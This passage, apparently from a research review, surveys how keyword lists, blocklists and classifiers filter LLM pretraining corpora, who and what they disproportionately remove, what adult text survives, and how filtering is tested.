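Some developers have kept the one-hit rule. The French open-source community OpenLLM-France trained its Lucie-7B model on text in five European languages and computer code. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers applied C4's filters, including the removal of documents with "toxic words", to web text in French, German, Spanish and Italian. They also removed web addresses on the UT1 list.

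The Lucie team took this text from RedPajama, a large collection of web pages from Common Crawl. RedPajama's makers had already calculated scores and labels for each page, including the results of C4's rules and matches with UT1, and the Lucie team used these instead of calculating its own. Applying C4's rule to pages that are already labeled takes almost no work, which may help explain why the rule is still used despite criticism.

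The filtered web text in these four languages comes to about 1,248 billion tokens, or 54% of the corpus. Gouvert and colleagues do not report how many pages the word rule removed, and they do not test the corpus without the rule. Findings about the English list may not apply to other languages, because the Shutterstock collection has a separate list for each language, and each list has its own ambiguous words.

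Most of Lucie's English web text came instead from FineWebEdu, whose makers used a classifier to select educational pages. The Lucie team describes removing sites that were already in its corpus or had not clearly allowed crawling, but does not mention a word filter. A French page could therefore be dropped for using one listed word, while a similar English page that the classifier had judged educational stayed.

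### Word lists beside classifiers

The developers of several leading models have described word lists only briefly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions counting "dirty words" to find adult websites that lists of blocked domains had missed. FLUX also uses words to catch some of what its site list misses, but Meta counted words in the text.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory filtered text for its InternLM2 model with a list of unsafe words, a list of blocked sites, and classifiers for pornography and toxicity. The model's 2024 technical report warns that blocking words can discard a large amount of data, so the lab was cautious about which words it listed. The classifiers could catch unsafe pages that a shorter list missed.

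OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company used a lexicon and its own classifiers to identify documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic content, and removed them before training. It does not explain how the two methods were combined. A novel with one explicit word might have been kept if both methods had to flag a document, but if either was enough, the lexicon could have caused the same kind of over-removal as C4's list.

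### How much developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports. They started from six leaderboards that rank English language models by ability or safety, then added papers that the first reports cited. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted the methods for dealing with harmful text into eight kinds.

| Kind | Method | Example |
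|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Choose pages by a signal such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from good text | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen |
| Rule-based | Apply word lists or other fixed rules | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Drop pages from listed sites | Falcon |
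| Human in the loop | Have people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

Their table lists only C4, Falcon and Google's Gemma as "rule-based", which understates the use of word lists. BLOOM appears only under "human in the loop", although its developers used word lists on the crawled part of its corpus. Llama 3 appears under "safety policy", with no mention that its developers counted dirty words.

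Ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Claude, are listed under a separate heading, "not mentioned". GPT-4 is there by mistake, since OpenAI's report does describe a filter for erotic text. The passage is easy to overlook because it is in the system card, a long account of the model's risks attached to the end of the report. Given this error, the reports on the other nine models are also worth checking before anyone concludes that they contain nothing on the subject.

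According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of early models such as BERT did not discuss harmful text in their training data. Later teams designed filters for it and often released their code and results, but secrecy then became the norm. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote Gemma's report as an example of the vague descriptions that have become common. It mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". A reader cannot tell from this whether the heuristics include a word list.

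The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. The survey grades each project's filters and data as fully, partly or not available, but does not count the grades by year. It also links the open period to an influential 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, although its main example, C4, dates from 2019. Because the survey selects models largely by leaderboard rank, it may give more weight to companies with commercial reasons for secrecy. Stranisci and Hardmeier name recent exceptions to the decline, including RedPajama and the Dolma corpus.

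OpenAI disclosed that it had used a lexicon to filter erotic text from GPT-4's training data, but not the lexicon's entries, the threshold or the share of text removed. Outsiders therefore cannot check, as they could with C4, whether the lexicon also removed sex education or court judgments.

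## Which people and subjects the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven public filters by running them on the same text, in addition to surveying technical reports. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed and sorted the people by gender and origin.

To do this, they built a record of 10.8 million people, mainly from Wikidata, a structured database maintained alongside Wikipedia. The record includes details such as gender, country of birth, ethnic group and occupation. They classify people as "Western" or "post-colonial" by country of birth, but also count members of certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial.

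Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and kept about 103,000 English documents in each, leaving out very short ones. A program picked out personal names and looked for Wikipedia articles with similar titles. It kept a name only if the article led to someone in the database.

Two of the seven filters were word lists: the Shutterstock list and a version of Hatebase that Thomas Davidson and colleagues refined in 2017 using a corpus of hate speech. Three were toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective, a program called profanity-check, and a FastText model used for the Dolma corpus. For Perspective and profanity-check, which give probabilities, Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more. The last two were quality classifiers, which drop documents that differ too much from Wikipedia or from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that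 Reddit users linked to and voted up.

| | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| Removed by Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Removed by Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Removed by Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Removed by FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
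| Removed by profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Removed by Wikipedia classifier | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Removed by OpenWebText classifier | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists here removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's filter removed the whole page. The table therefore shows how often listed words occur in the same sentence as a name, and a corpus like C4 would lose more text.

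### The words that matched

The five Shutterstock entries that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were selected because they name people, so some matches for "dick" presumably referred to men called Dick. Such matches would raise the removal rate for men, so the gap between men and women in sexual language may be wider than the table suggests.

The top entries in Hatebase, a list of hate speech, were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "of white" and a slur for lesbians. "Married to" is common in biographies, so a filter with this entry deletes sentences that say whom somebody married. "Of white" would match "a dress of white silk". "Slave" and "blacks" occur in histories of slavery and segregation, which may be why this list removed post-colonial people at higher rates than Western people, while the Shutterstock list removed Western people at higher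 rates.

The classifiers also often flagged different sentences. FastText flagged 2,649 and profanity-check 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Perspective flagged only 459, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those too. A developer who replaces one toxicity classifier with another that flags a similar amount of text could therefore remove mostly different text.

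### Do women always lose most?

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, all five filters, which were word lists and toxicity classifiers, removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. Four of the filters also removed mentions of post-colonial women at a higher rate than mentions of post-colonial men, while Perspective removed 0.11% of both. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but this does not hold across origins, because the Hatebase list removed 0.6% of mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5% of mentions of Western women.

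Some of the gaps are also tiny. Perspective's rates for Western men and women differ by 0.02 percentage points, or about four of the 22,185 mentions of Western women in a sample. The Hatebase rates for the same two groups are 0.4% and 0.5%, but these figures are rounded, so the true difference could be close to zero. The evidence of a gap is much stronger for the other three filters. The Shutterstock list removed women at nearly twice the rate of men in both origin groups, and FastText and profanity-check removed Western women at three to four times the rate of Western men.

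Occupation may be one reason. Among Western women in the unfiltered samples, the five most common occupations were actor, film actor, singer, television actor and writer. Among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged, the most common was "pornographic actor", which was not in the unfiltered top five. For post-colonial women, "model" was in the top five only in the flagged sentences. For Western men, the five most common occupations were the same in the unfiltered samples and the flagged sentences.

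So part of the gap comes from the filters removing text that developers want removed. The Shutterstock list removed about 930 mentions of Western women per sample. If about 430 of these were mentions of pornographic performers, the removal rate for all other Western women would equal the rate for Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier rank the occupations without giving counts, so the true number could be well above or below 430. They accept that removing this kind of text is not necessarily bad, but note that it still leaves fewer mentions of women in the corpus.

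Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after sentences matching the Shutterstock list are removed. Most of the imbalance was therefore already in the crawl, or in the encyclopedia used to identify people, and the filter made it slightly worse. Removing whole pages could have a larger effect, but this experiment did not measure it.

The experiment also covers only people with encyclopedia entries. Wikipedia has more articles about men than about women and more about Westerners than about others, as Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge. Most people on the web have no article, and writers often refer to groups without naming anyone, as in "the nurses" or "Nigerian women". A count like this one would not show the high removal rates in C4 for pages in African American English and pages mentioning sexual orientation.

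### Quality classifiers remove more men

Both quality classifiers reverse the pattern. The OpenWebText classifier removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It removed so much text that it changed the balance of mentions more than any word list did, raising women's share from 21.5% to 24.7%.

The OpenWebText and Wikipedia classifiers removed a smaller share of harmful sentences than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted sentences as harmful if word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged them. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the harmful ones. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but 93.5% (according to the paper's text) or 90.5% (according to its table) of the harmful ones.

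Subject matter may explain why the filters affected men more. If a quality classifier gives low scores to the kinds of pages on which men's names are common, it will remove more mentions of men even if it doesn't respond to gender. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test this, but other researchers have measured how filters treat different subjects.

### How a topic shrinks without a topic list

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and paired each one with another page chosen at random from the same site. They grouped the sites into 50 clusters by the vocabulary of their "about" pages, then ran ten filters on the other pages.

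One of these filters was the set of rules that DeepMind used for its model Gopher. Several later developers adopted the same rules. None of them refers to a topic. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, for example, and more than 80% of its words must contain a letter. Other rules limit repeated lines and phrases. Overall, the rules removed about 28% of pages, but the rate varied widely between clusters:

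| Cluster | Removed by any rule | Wrong length | Too much repetition | Too few common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Furniture and jewellery | 42% | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| Photography | 35% | 29% | 16% | 14% |
| Food and restaurants | 32% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Health and mental health care | 21% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Law | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The last column is also a word list, but here a page fails if it contains fewer than two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". These words aren't tied to any topic, but they are common in sentences and rare in product lists.

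A shop's page for a coat might have a photograph, a price, a list of sizes and colours, and the names of six similar coats. If it has only 40 words, uses "wool coat" seven times and contains no full sentence, it would fail the length rule and probably the other two. A law firm has to explain its services in sentences, so its pages tend to pass all three. Many pages in the fashion cluster must have broken more than one rule, because the three rates in the table add up to 78% but the rules removed only 47% of the cluster's pages.

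Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from heavily filtered clusters. The pages that scored poorly in tests for English mostly listed product names and specifications, and the original web pages appeared to have relied on pictures. Much of what the rules removed was probably of little use to a model that learns only from text, though the rules would also remove a short, well-written note on how to wash wool.

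The effect on a corpus depends on how a topic's removal rate compares with the average. If a topic makes up a share s of the corpus, and the rules remove a share r of its pages and a share R of all pages, its new share is

s × (1 − r) / (1 − R).

For fashion, the multiplier is 0.53/0.72, or about 0.73, so its share of the corpus falls by roughly a quarter. For health, it is 0.79/0.72, or about 1.09, so its share rises even though the rules remove about a fifth of health pages.

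Removal rates also differed between professions. On personal websites, the rules removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 38% of those by illustrators, compared with 16% for counsellors. Rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

These figures describe websites, but a random page from a fashion site may not be about fashion and could be a returns policy, for example. The sample also leaves out sites without an "about" page, so the rates might differ for the web as a whole.

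### English detectors

Filters that keep only English pages, which most developers of English models use, also removed fashion pages at a higher rate than pages overall. When Lucy and colleagues dropped the 10% of pages that a FastText language detector scored as least English, the fashion cluster lost 21% of its pages. Brand names and product codes contain little evidence of any language.

Region mattered more for language detectors than for the Gopher rules. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject explains part of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about manufacturing and equipment that also scored poorly elsewhere. But pages from Asia still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and page length. Some contained names of people and places that the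 detectors misidentified as another language. Others were in two languages, such as an English page with a Chinese translation below, and a rule applied to the whole page can discard the English along with the Chinese.

### Stronger and weaker filters

Classifiers that choose text by quality can change the mix of topics much more than the Gopher rules do. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a test in which two classifiers each selected about 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 200 billion. One, from the makers of FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value. The other, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

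| Topic | Share of the corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

If these figures are shares of tokens, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about a third of the health text and only 2% of the fashion text. It was built to select educational text, not to exclude fashion, but evidently identified little educational text on fashion pages.

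A developer can avoid some of this by loosening the rules. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus filtered with a recalibrated rule set based on Gopher's. With the usual thresholds, the rules kept 32.6% of documents. Li and colleagues dropped five rules and relaxed three others, for instance by lowering the minimum length from 50 words to 25. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming from all the rules, because a page full of formulas can fail the test for words that contain letters. The new version kept 87.3% of documents, and no broad subject lost much of its share.

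Some of the extra pages that the loosened rules kept were poor, so the difference between 32.6% and 87.3% does not by itself prove, as Li and colleagues believe it does, that the usual rules discard too much useful text. The next filter in the pipeline, a model that scored pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, removed about a third of the documents that the loosened rules had kept. But it barely affected pages about clothing, so a filter can be fairly strict about how a page is written without removing most pages about fashion.

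### Pornography blockers and health pages in 2002

Filters blocked health information long before developers used them on pretraining corpora. In 2000, the US Congress required schools and libraries to install pornography blockers or lose some federal funding. Two years later, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested whether such software also blocked health information (*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*).

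The researchers imitated a teenager looking for information, with 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the results by hand and added a list of popular health sites for teenagers, which gave them 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. Then they tried to open each site through seven blocking products, at two or three levels of strictness. A companion report by Richardson and Resnick, *See No Evil*, explains what each level covered.

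| Setting | What it was meant to block | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Pornography only | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | Also subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | Anything a school might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating | 24% | 91% |

By these rates, the strictest setting blocked about 20 more pornographic sites and about 690 more health sites in the test than the mildest setting did. It blocked some of those health sites intentionally, because it was designed to cover subjects such as tobacco. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. At the mildest setting, all the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

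The errors behind the 1.4% average were concentrated on a few subjects. Even at the mildest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". Government Technology's *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites* reports that at the intermediate setting they blocked 27% of sites about condoms. The Advocate (2002) reported that the blocked sites included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and another on birth control from the Food and Drug Administration. A filter can therefore have a low average rate of over-removal and still wrongly remove a large share of the pages close to its target topic.

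The study tested finished products, so it does not show how many of the errors came from word lists. Its figures do suggest how much is lost when filters are combined. Richardson and Resnick found that, at the mildest setting, the average product blocked only about 10% of safe-sex sites, but 33% of the sites were blocked by at least one product. Six products that each blocked a random 10%, independently of the others, would together have blocked 47%, so the errors overlapped only in part. Unlike a library, which uses one product, a pretraining corpus often passes through several filters in turn and loses whatever any one of them removes.

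Current filters can also remove useful information. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the decisions of four pretraining filters with those of human annotators, who marked 76 sentences as practical information worth keeping. Three of the filters passed one of these sentences, but Dolma's filter flagged it. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with the health condition it concerned would otherwise lose information. Running all four filters in sequence would have removed it.

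## What adult text remains after filtering

Researchers still find adult text in filtered corpora. Sometimes the developers never compared the text with a word list. In other cases, the list may not have covered a page's language, slang or spelling. Some sexual writing also contains no word that anyone would list. Nobody has measured how much text survives for each reason, but recent audits show how most of them work.

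### Pornographic spam in a Slovak corpus

The developers of FineWeb2 used a single adjustable process to make corpora in more than a thousand languages from Common Crawl. They could not test every language, so they asked users to review the ones they know. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to complete a task, to review the Slovak corpus. That corpus has 26.5 million documents from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024.

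The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It could count and group documents by their metadata without limit, but could read at most 300 documents per run. It was told to look for systematic faults, but was not given any specific kind to look for, such as spam or pornography. The metadata included how many times each document matched a profanity list, which Šuppa and colleagues do not identify.

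The agent worked in four steps:

1. It looked for odd patterns in the counts, such as unusual groups of websites, and formed a guess about a fault.
2. It read some documents that should have the fault and some that should not.
3. It wrote a rule, such as "more than five bad words", and a tool counted the matching documents in the whole corpus.
4. It read a random sample of the matches to see what the rule caught by mistake, then saved the rule with an estimate of its precision.

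All three runs of the agent found pornographic spam, and each settled on a different rule. A native speaker of Slovak then labelled a sample of the documents each rule had selected, without knowing which rule had selected which document.

| Rule | Documents selected | Share of corpus | Defective in the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three bad words | 102,474 | 0.387% | 16 of 19 |
| At least three, and the site's address does not end in .sk or .cz | 94,946 | 0.359% | 10 of 12 |
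| More than five bad words | 52,354 | 0.198% | 20 of 20 |

"Defective" here means that a document was not in Slovak or was junk, such as a list of keywords or incoherent machine-made text. Among 25 documents drawn at random from the corpus, the speaker found two defective. The labels therefore show that nearly all the selected pages were useless as Slovak text, but not that they were pornographic, as the agent described them. The speaker's check did not always support the agent's reports. The agent had reported a network of machine-translated health pages as a fault, but the speaker found only one of 14 defective.

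The table gives a rough idea of what a higher threshold would do. If 84% of the 102,474 documents are defective, and so are all 52,354 with more than five bad words, then about 34,000 of the 50,120 documents with three to five bad words are defective too. Raising the threshold from three bad words to six would therefore keep about 16,000 usable documents, but also about 34,000 defective ones. Because the samples contained only 19 and 20 documents, these estimates could easily be off by many thousands.

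The rules can't be used to estimate how much adult text the corpus contains, because Šuppa and colleagues measured their precision but not their recall. In a comparison test, the same model checked the 300 documents with the lowest language scores and found a separate network of 1,717 adult tag pages. At least some of these pages had fewer than three bad words. If all of them had met the three-word rule, the researchers' grouping method would have merged the network with the other spam.

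### Why the list had not kept the spam out

A simple count of bad words finds this spam, but nobody had used one as a filter. The original FineWeb2 does not include the count. A later copy of the Slovak part, which has extra metadata, includes it only as a label.

The FineWeb2 pipeline, as Šuppa and colleagues describe it, identifies each page's language, applies general quality rules and removes duplicates. The spam passed all of these checks. Much of it consists of tags from pornographic videos, machine-translated into Slovak and strung together, often with a language score above 0.99. Low language scores, disagreement between language detectors and large numbers of near-copies would each have flagged at most 10% of the 52,354 pages. Some of the spam repeats the English words "Sex Movies" dozens of times, so even an English word list would have caught part of it.

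Šuppa and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could have found the same spam without an agent by sorting the documents by their bad-word count. The agent measured how common the spam was and produced a rule that others can run on later versions of the corpus. All the rules from the audit together take 0.7 seconds to run on the 26.5 million documents, because the counts already exist.

Pages with more than five bad words averaged 0.198% of the crawls, but their share changed greatly over time. They made up 1.4% of one crawl from autumn 2020 and only about 0.01% of the eight newest crawls. A filter written for this spam would remove little from a corpus made only from recent crawls. By then a different kind of spam had replaced it. The agent's largest finding was a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, mostly about money, which made up 38.7% of one crawl from 2023.

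### Adult sites missing from a blocklist

Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, describe a corpus in 193 languages, made from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They dropped every page whose address was on the adult list of UT1, a collection of site lists that schools use to block websites. They also removed near-copies, pages of under 500 characters, pages with low quality scores and pages in an uncertain language. They don't mention checking the text itself for sexual words.

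Team members then read samples of the remaining text in 22 languages they speak. For each language they took 50 random documents from each of four groups of crawls, older and newer ones from both archives, for a total of 200. The exception was Russian, where three people read 600 in all. The readers saw only the text, and for documents of more than 1,000 characters, only two 500-character extracts. They marked anything that looked like pornography.

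After filtering, no adult text was found in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Czech and Slovak. The share was 1% in seven languages, including English, German and Spanish, 2% in Hindi, Russian and Norwegian Bokmål, and 6% in Turkish.

A sample of 200 is too small to measure precisely how common rare pages are. If a reader finds none, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result for Slovak is compatible with the Slovak audit, because if 0.387% of documents were pornographic spam, a random sample of 200 would contain none about 46% of the time.

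The Turkish figure still stands out. It corresponds to about 12 documents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The Turkish part of the corpus has about 117 million documents, so if 6% of them were pornographic, it would contain about seven million pornographic pages.

Burchell and colleagues do not explain the difference. UT1 may contain fewer of the adult sites that publish in Turkish, but nobody has tested this. They report that no pornographic site is among the most common websites in any of their languages, and take this as a sign that the filter worked. It probably did work on large sites, which are the easiest to find and list. A blocklist is much less effective against spam spread across many small sites. The pages with more than five bad words in the Slovak corpus came from at least 60 seemingly unrelated domains, many named after people or companies, and their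 owners can register new domains once the old ones are listed.

### Sexual pages without a listed word

C4 is the clearest test of what a strict word list misses, because any sexual page left in it contains no word on the Shutterstock list.

To look for such pages, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, an English corpus also made from Common Crawl. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), they describe using OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the pages by subject and intent. The subjects were hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. GPT-4o rated each page as safe, topical or toxic on each subject. Topical pages discuss a sensitive subject without promoting harm, and the sexual examples are clinical health advice, nudity in art and education about consent. Toxic sexual pages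 include pornography and anything that makes sex without consent seem normal.

| Corpus | Toxic sexual pages | Topical sexual pages | Topical pages on the other four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% | 9.3% |

The 2.2% for Common Crawl is close to the share of pages with at least one sexual hit in Luccioni and Viviano's 2021 survey, although the two studies used different methods and samples. In C4, 0.5% of 365 million pages would be about 1.8 million pages.

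Mendu and colleagues report that 78% of the toxic sexual pages in Common Crawl were explicit pornography. In C4 and FineWeb, 52% of the toxic sexual pages were subtler, such as those that sexualise people through "racy descriptions". These are hard to catch with a word list, because a writer can describe someone's body suggestively in words that also appear in fashion magazines.

The drop from 2.2% to 0.5% doesn't measure the list's recall, because C4's other rules also removed most of the crawl and may have removed pornography at a higher or lower rate than other text. Mendu and colleagues believe that FineWeb was also filtered by sexual keywords, but the only source they give is the Shutterstock list itself.

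C4's list also appears to have removed a lot of harmless text about sex. Topical pages on the other four subjects are about 2.2 times as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, probably because the quality rules removed so many shopping pages and other clutter. Topical sexual pages should have become more common too, as they did in FineWeb, but their share stayed at 0.5%. If it would otherwise have risen to about 1.1%, something specific to sexual text removed roughly half of these pages, most likely the word list. On this evidence, C4 ended up with as many toxic sexual pages as topical ones.

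These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Two experts labelled 491 pages to test it, including 41 that were sexual and toxic. On those, its precision was 89% and its recall 87%. Most of the test pages were difficult cases that GPT-4o had picked out of a million random pages as possibly harmful, so its error rate on ordinary pages should be lower.

### A classifier as an alternative

Running GPT-4o on a whole corpus would be expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier called HarmFormer on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. It has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens. For toxic sexual pages, it had 92% precision and 88% recall. GPT-4o also labelled the test pages, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

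They also compared it with existing tools on 1,680 short texts, 522 of them harmful, that OpenAI published for testing content filters. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of harmless texts that each tool flagged.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 82% | 55% | 66% | 5% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3, with examples | 64% | 78% | 70% | 20% |
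| HarmFormer | 64% | 84% | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with the team's instructions | 72% | 91% | 80% | 16% |

HarmFormer missed far fewer harmful texts than Perspective but flagged about four times as many harmless ones. Its higher F1 score would not do much to reassure a developer worried about removing too much harmless text. The test covers hate, violence and self-harm as well as sex. Mendu and colleagues argue that keyword filters lack precision, but they did not run one on the same texts.

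### Chinese slang in a model's vocabulary

Outsiders cannot read the training data of most commercial models, but they can often see the tokeniser's vocabulary. The usual kind of tokeniser starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, so a phrase becomes a single token only if it occurs very often in the text used to build the vocabulary. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that its longest Chinese token meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts blamed poor data cleaning.

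In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the whole Chinese vocabulary. They classified 219 (13.2%) of the roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters as adult content and 459 (27.7%) as online gambling. The figure in the abstract of the published version is 23%, apparently because it also covers shorter tokens.

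The 41% figure is not the share of Chinese text that was spam. Spammers repeat fixed phrases word for word, and that repetition turns a phrase into a token, while most ordinary Chinese words have only one or two characters. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, was spam, including gambling, unofficial games and video sites as well as pornography.

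Many of the phrases would be hard to include in a word list. One token means "green grass" but is also the name of well-known pornographic software. A common term for a pornographic film combines the characters for "wool" and "film", and only the two together identify the topic. The labellers searched Google for unclear phrases and labelled a phrase adult or gambling if at least three of the first five results were. Unlike Empath's crowd check, this method bases the label on pages that use the phrase, though the result changes as slang changes.

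Even a perfect list would leave the developer with a difficult choice about pages that mix ordinary text with spam. Zhang and colleagues found a news page in mC4 with ordinary text in the middle and gambling spam at the top and bottom, where one phrase occurs 67 times. Removing only the lines of spam would work better here than keeping or dropping the whole page.

### From the vocabulary to the training data

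Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of this text was in GPT-4o's training data. Tokens that the tokeniser adds later are generally rarer, so they fitted a formula that predicts a token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary. The formula gave a spam share of 3.13% on mC4, nearly 1.5 times the 2.14% they had counted.

Researchers estimated that web pages mentioning a particular Japanese pornographic performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. The performer's name is token number 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Using a formula that estimates a token's frequency from its number, they calculated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The name accounts for about one part in 6,000 of the text on pages that mention the performer, which gives the 0.5% estimate. To check it, the researchers mixed such pages into an open corpus at a rate of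 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name was token number 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

The check shows that 0.5% could produce such a vocabulary, but not that GPT-4o learned from these pages. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from raw text and filtered the training data afterwards. This explanation fits the model's behaviour fairly well, since GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of the spam tokens, which it often failed even to repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model saw the spam in pretraining but not in later training. Either could be true, so the tokens are only weak evidence of what remained after filtering, though they are good evidence that the text OpenAI collected contained spam.

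### Altered spelling and missing languages

None of these audits measured how much adult text gets through because of altered spelling. A filter can look for near matches, but these bring in many unrelated words. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2 and looked up lists of curses and slurs. They did not measure sexual text, but they compared kinds of matching. In Swiss German, an exact search found about 15 documents per term on average, while a search that also accepted words one or two letters different found about 520. Some of the extra matches will have been real variants, since Swiss German has no standard spelling, but a search this loose for "climat" can also match "climax". In German, the looser search took about 3.5 seconds per term,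 against 0.2 seconds for an exact search.

The lack of lists for many languages is a simpler problem but a large one. The Shutterstock collection covers 27 languages and HPLT covers 193, so the collection has no list for at least 166 of HPLT's languages. For each of these, somebody would have to write a list, as native speakers did for ROOTS, and then find a speaker to read what it removes and what it leaves behind.

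## How word-list filtering changes the trained model

Researchers have to train models with and without a filter to see how it changes them, because counting the removed pages doesn't show this. Such training is expensive. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000.

The most detailed experiment with a word list concerns biology. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew general biology but lacked knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions that test background knowledge of weapons-related biology and do not ask for instructions. The benchmark comes with 24,453 research papers on such subjects and 66,360 on general biology for comparison.

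### A list written by a language model

O'Brien and colleagues kept some of the papers for testing and made the list from the rest in three steps:

1. They gave 15,231 target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. They told it to leave out words that had become common during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus".
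2. They asked the same model whether each term, taken by itself, was relevant to biological risks.
3. They compared the target papers with the general ones and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers.

This left 6,178 terms. The 40% rule is fairly lenient. Target papers made up about a fifth of the labelled papers, so a term spread evenly across all of them would have about 20% of its occurrences in target papers. To pass, a term had to be roughly two and a half times as common in target papers as in the others. The comparison used only research papers, so it could not measure how often a term occurs on hospital or charity websites.

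O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms. Many are ordinary medical vocabulary:

| Entry | Where a reader might meet it |
|---|---|
| microcephaly | Advice on Zika in pregnancy, which can cause this condition in babies |
| Aedes albopictus | Travel advice about the tiger mosquito |
| Ixodes ricinus | Guidance on ticks and Lyme disease |
| elvitegravir | A patient leaflet for an HIV drug |
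| inactivated vaccine | Information about flu vaccination |
| herpes simplex virus type 1 | An article on cold sores |
| immunosuppressive therapies | Advice for people with a transplant |
| hematopoiesis | A textbook chapter on how the body makes blood |

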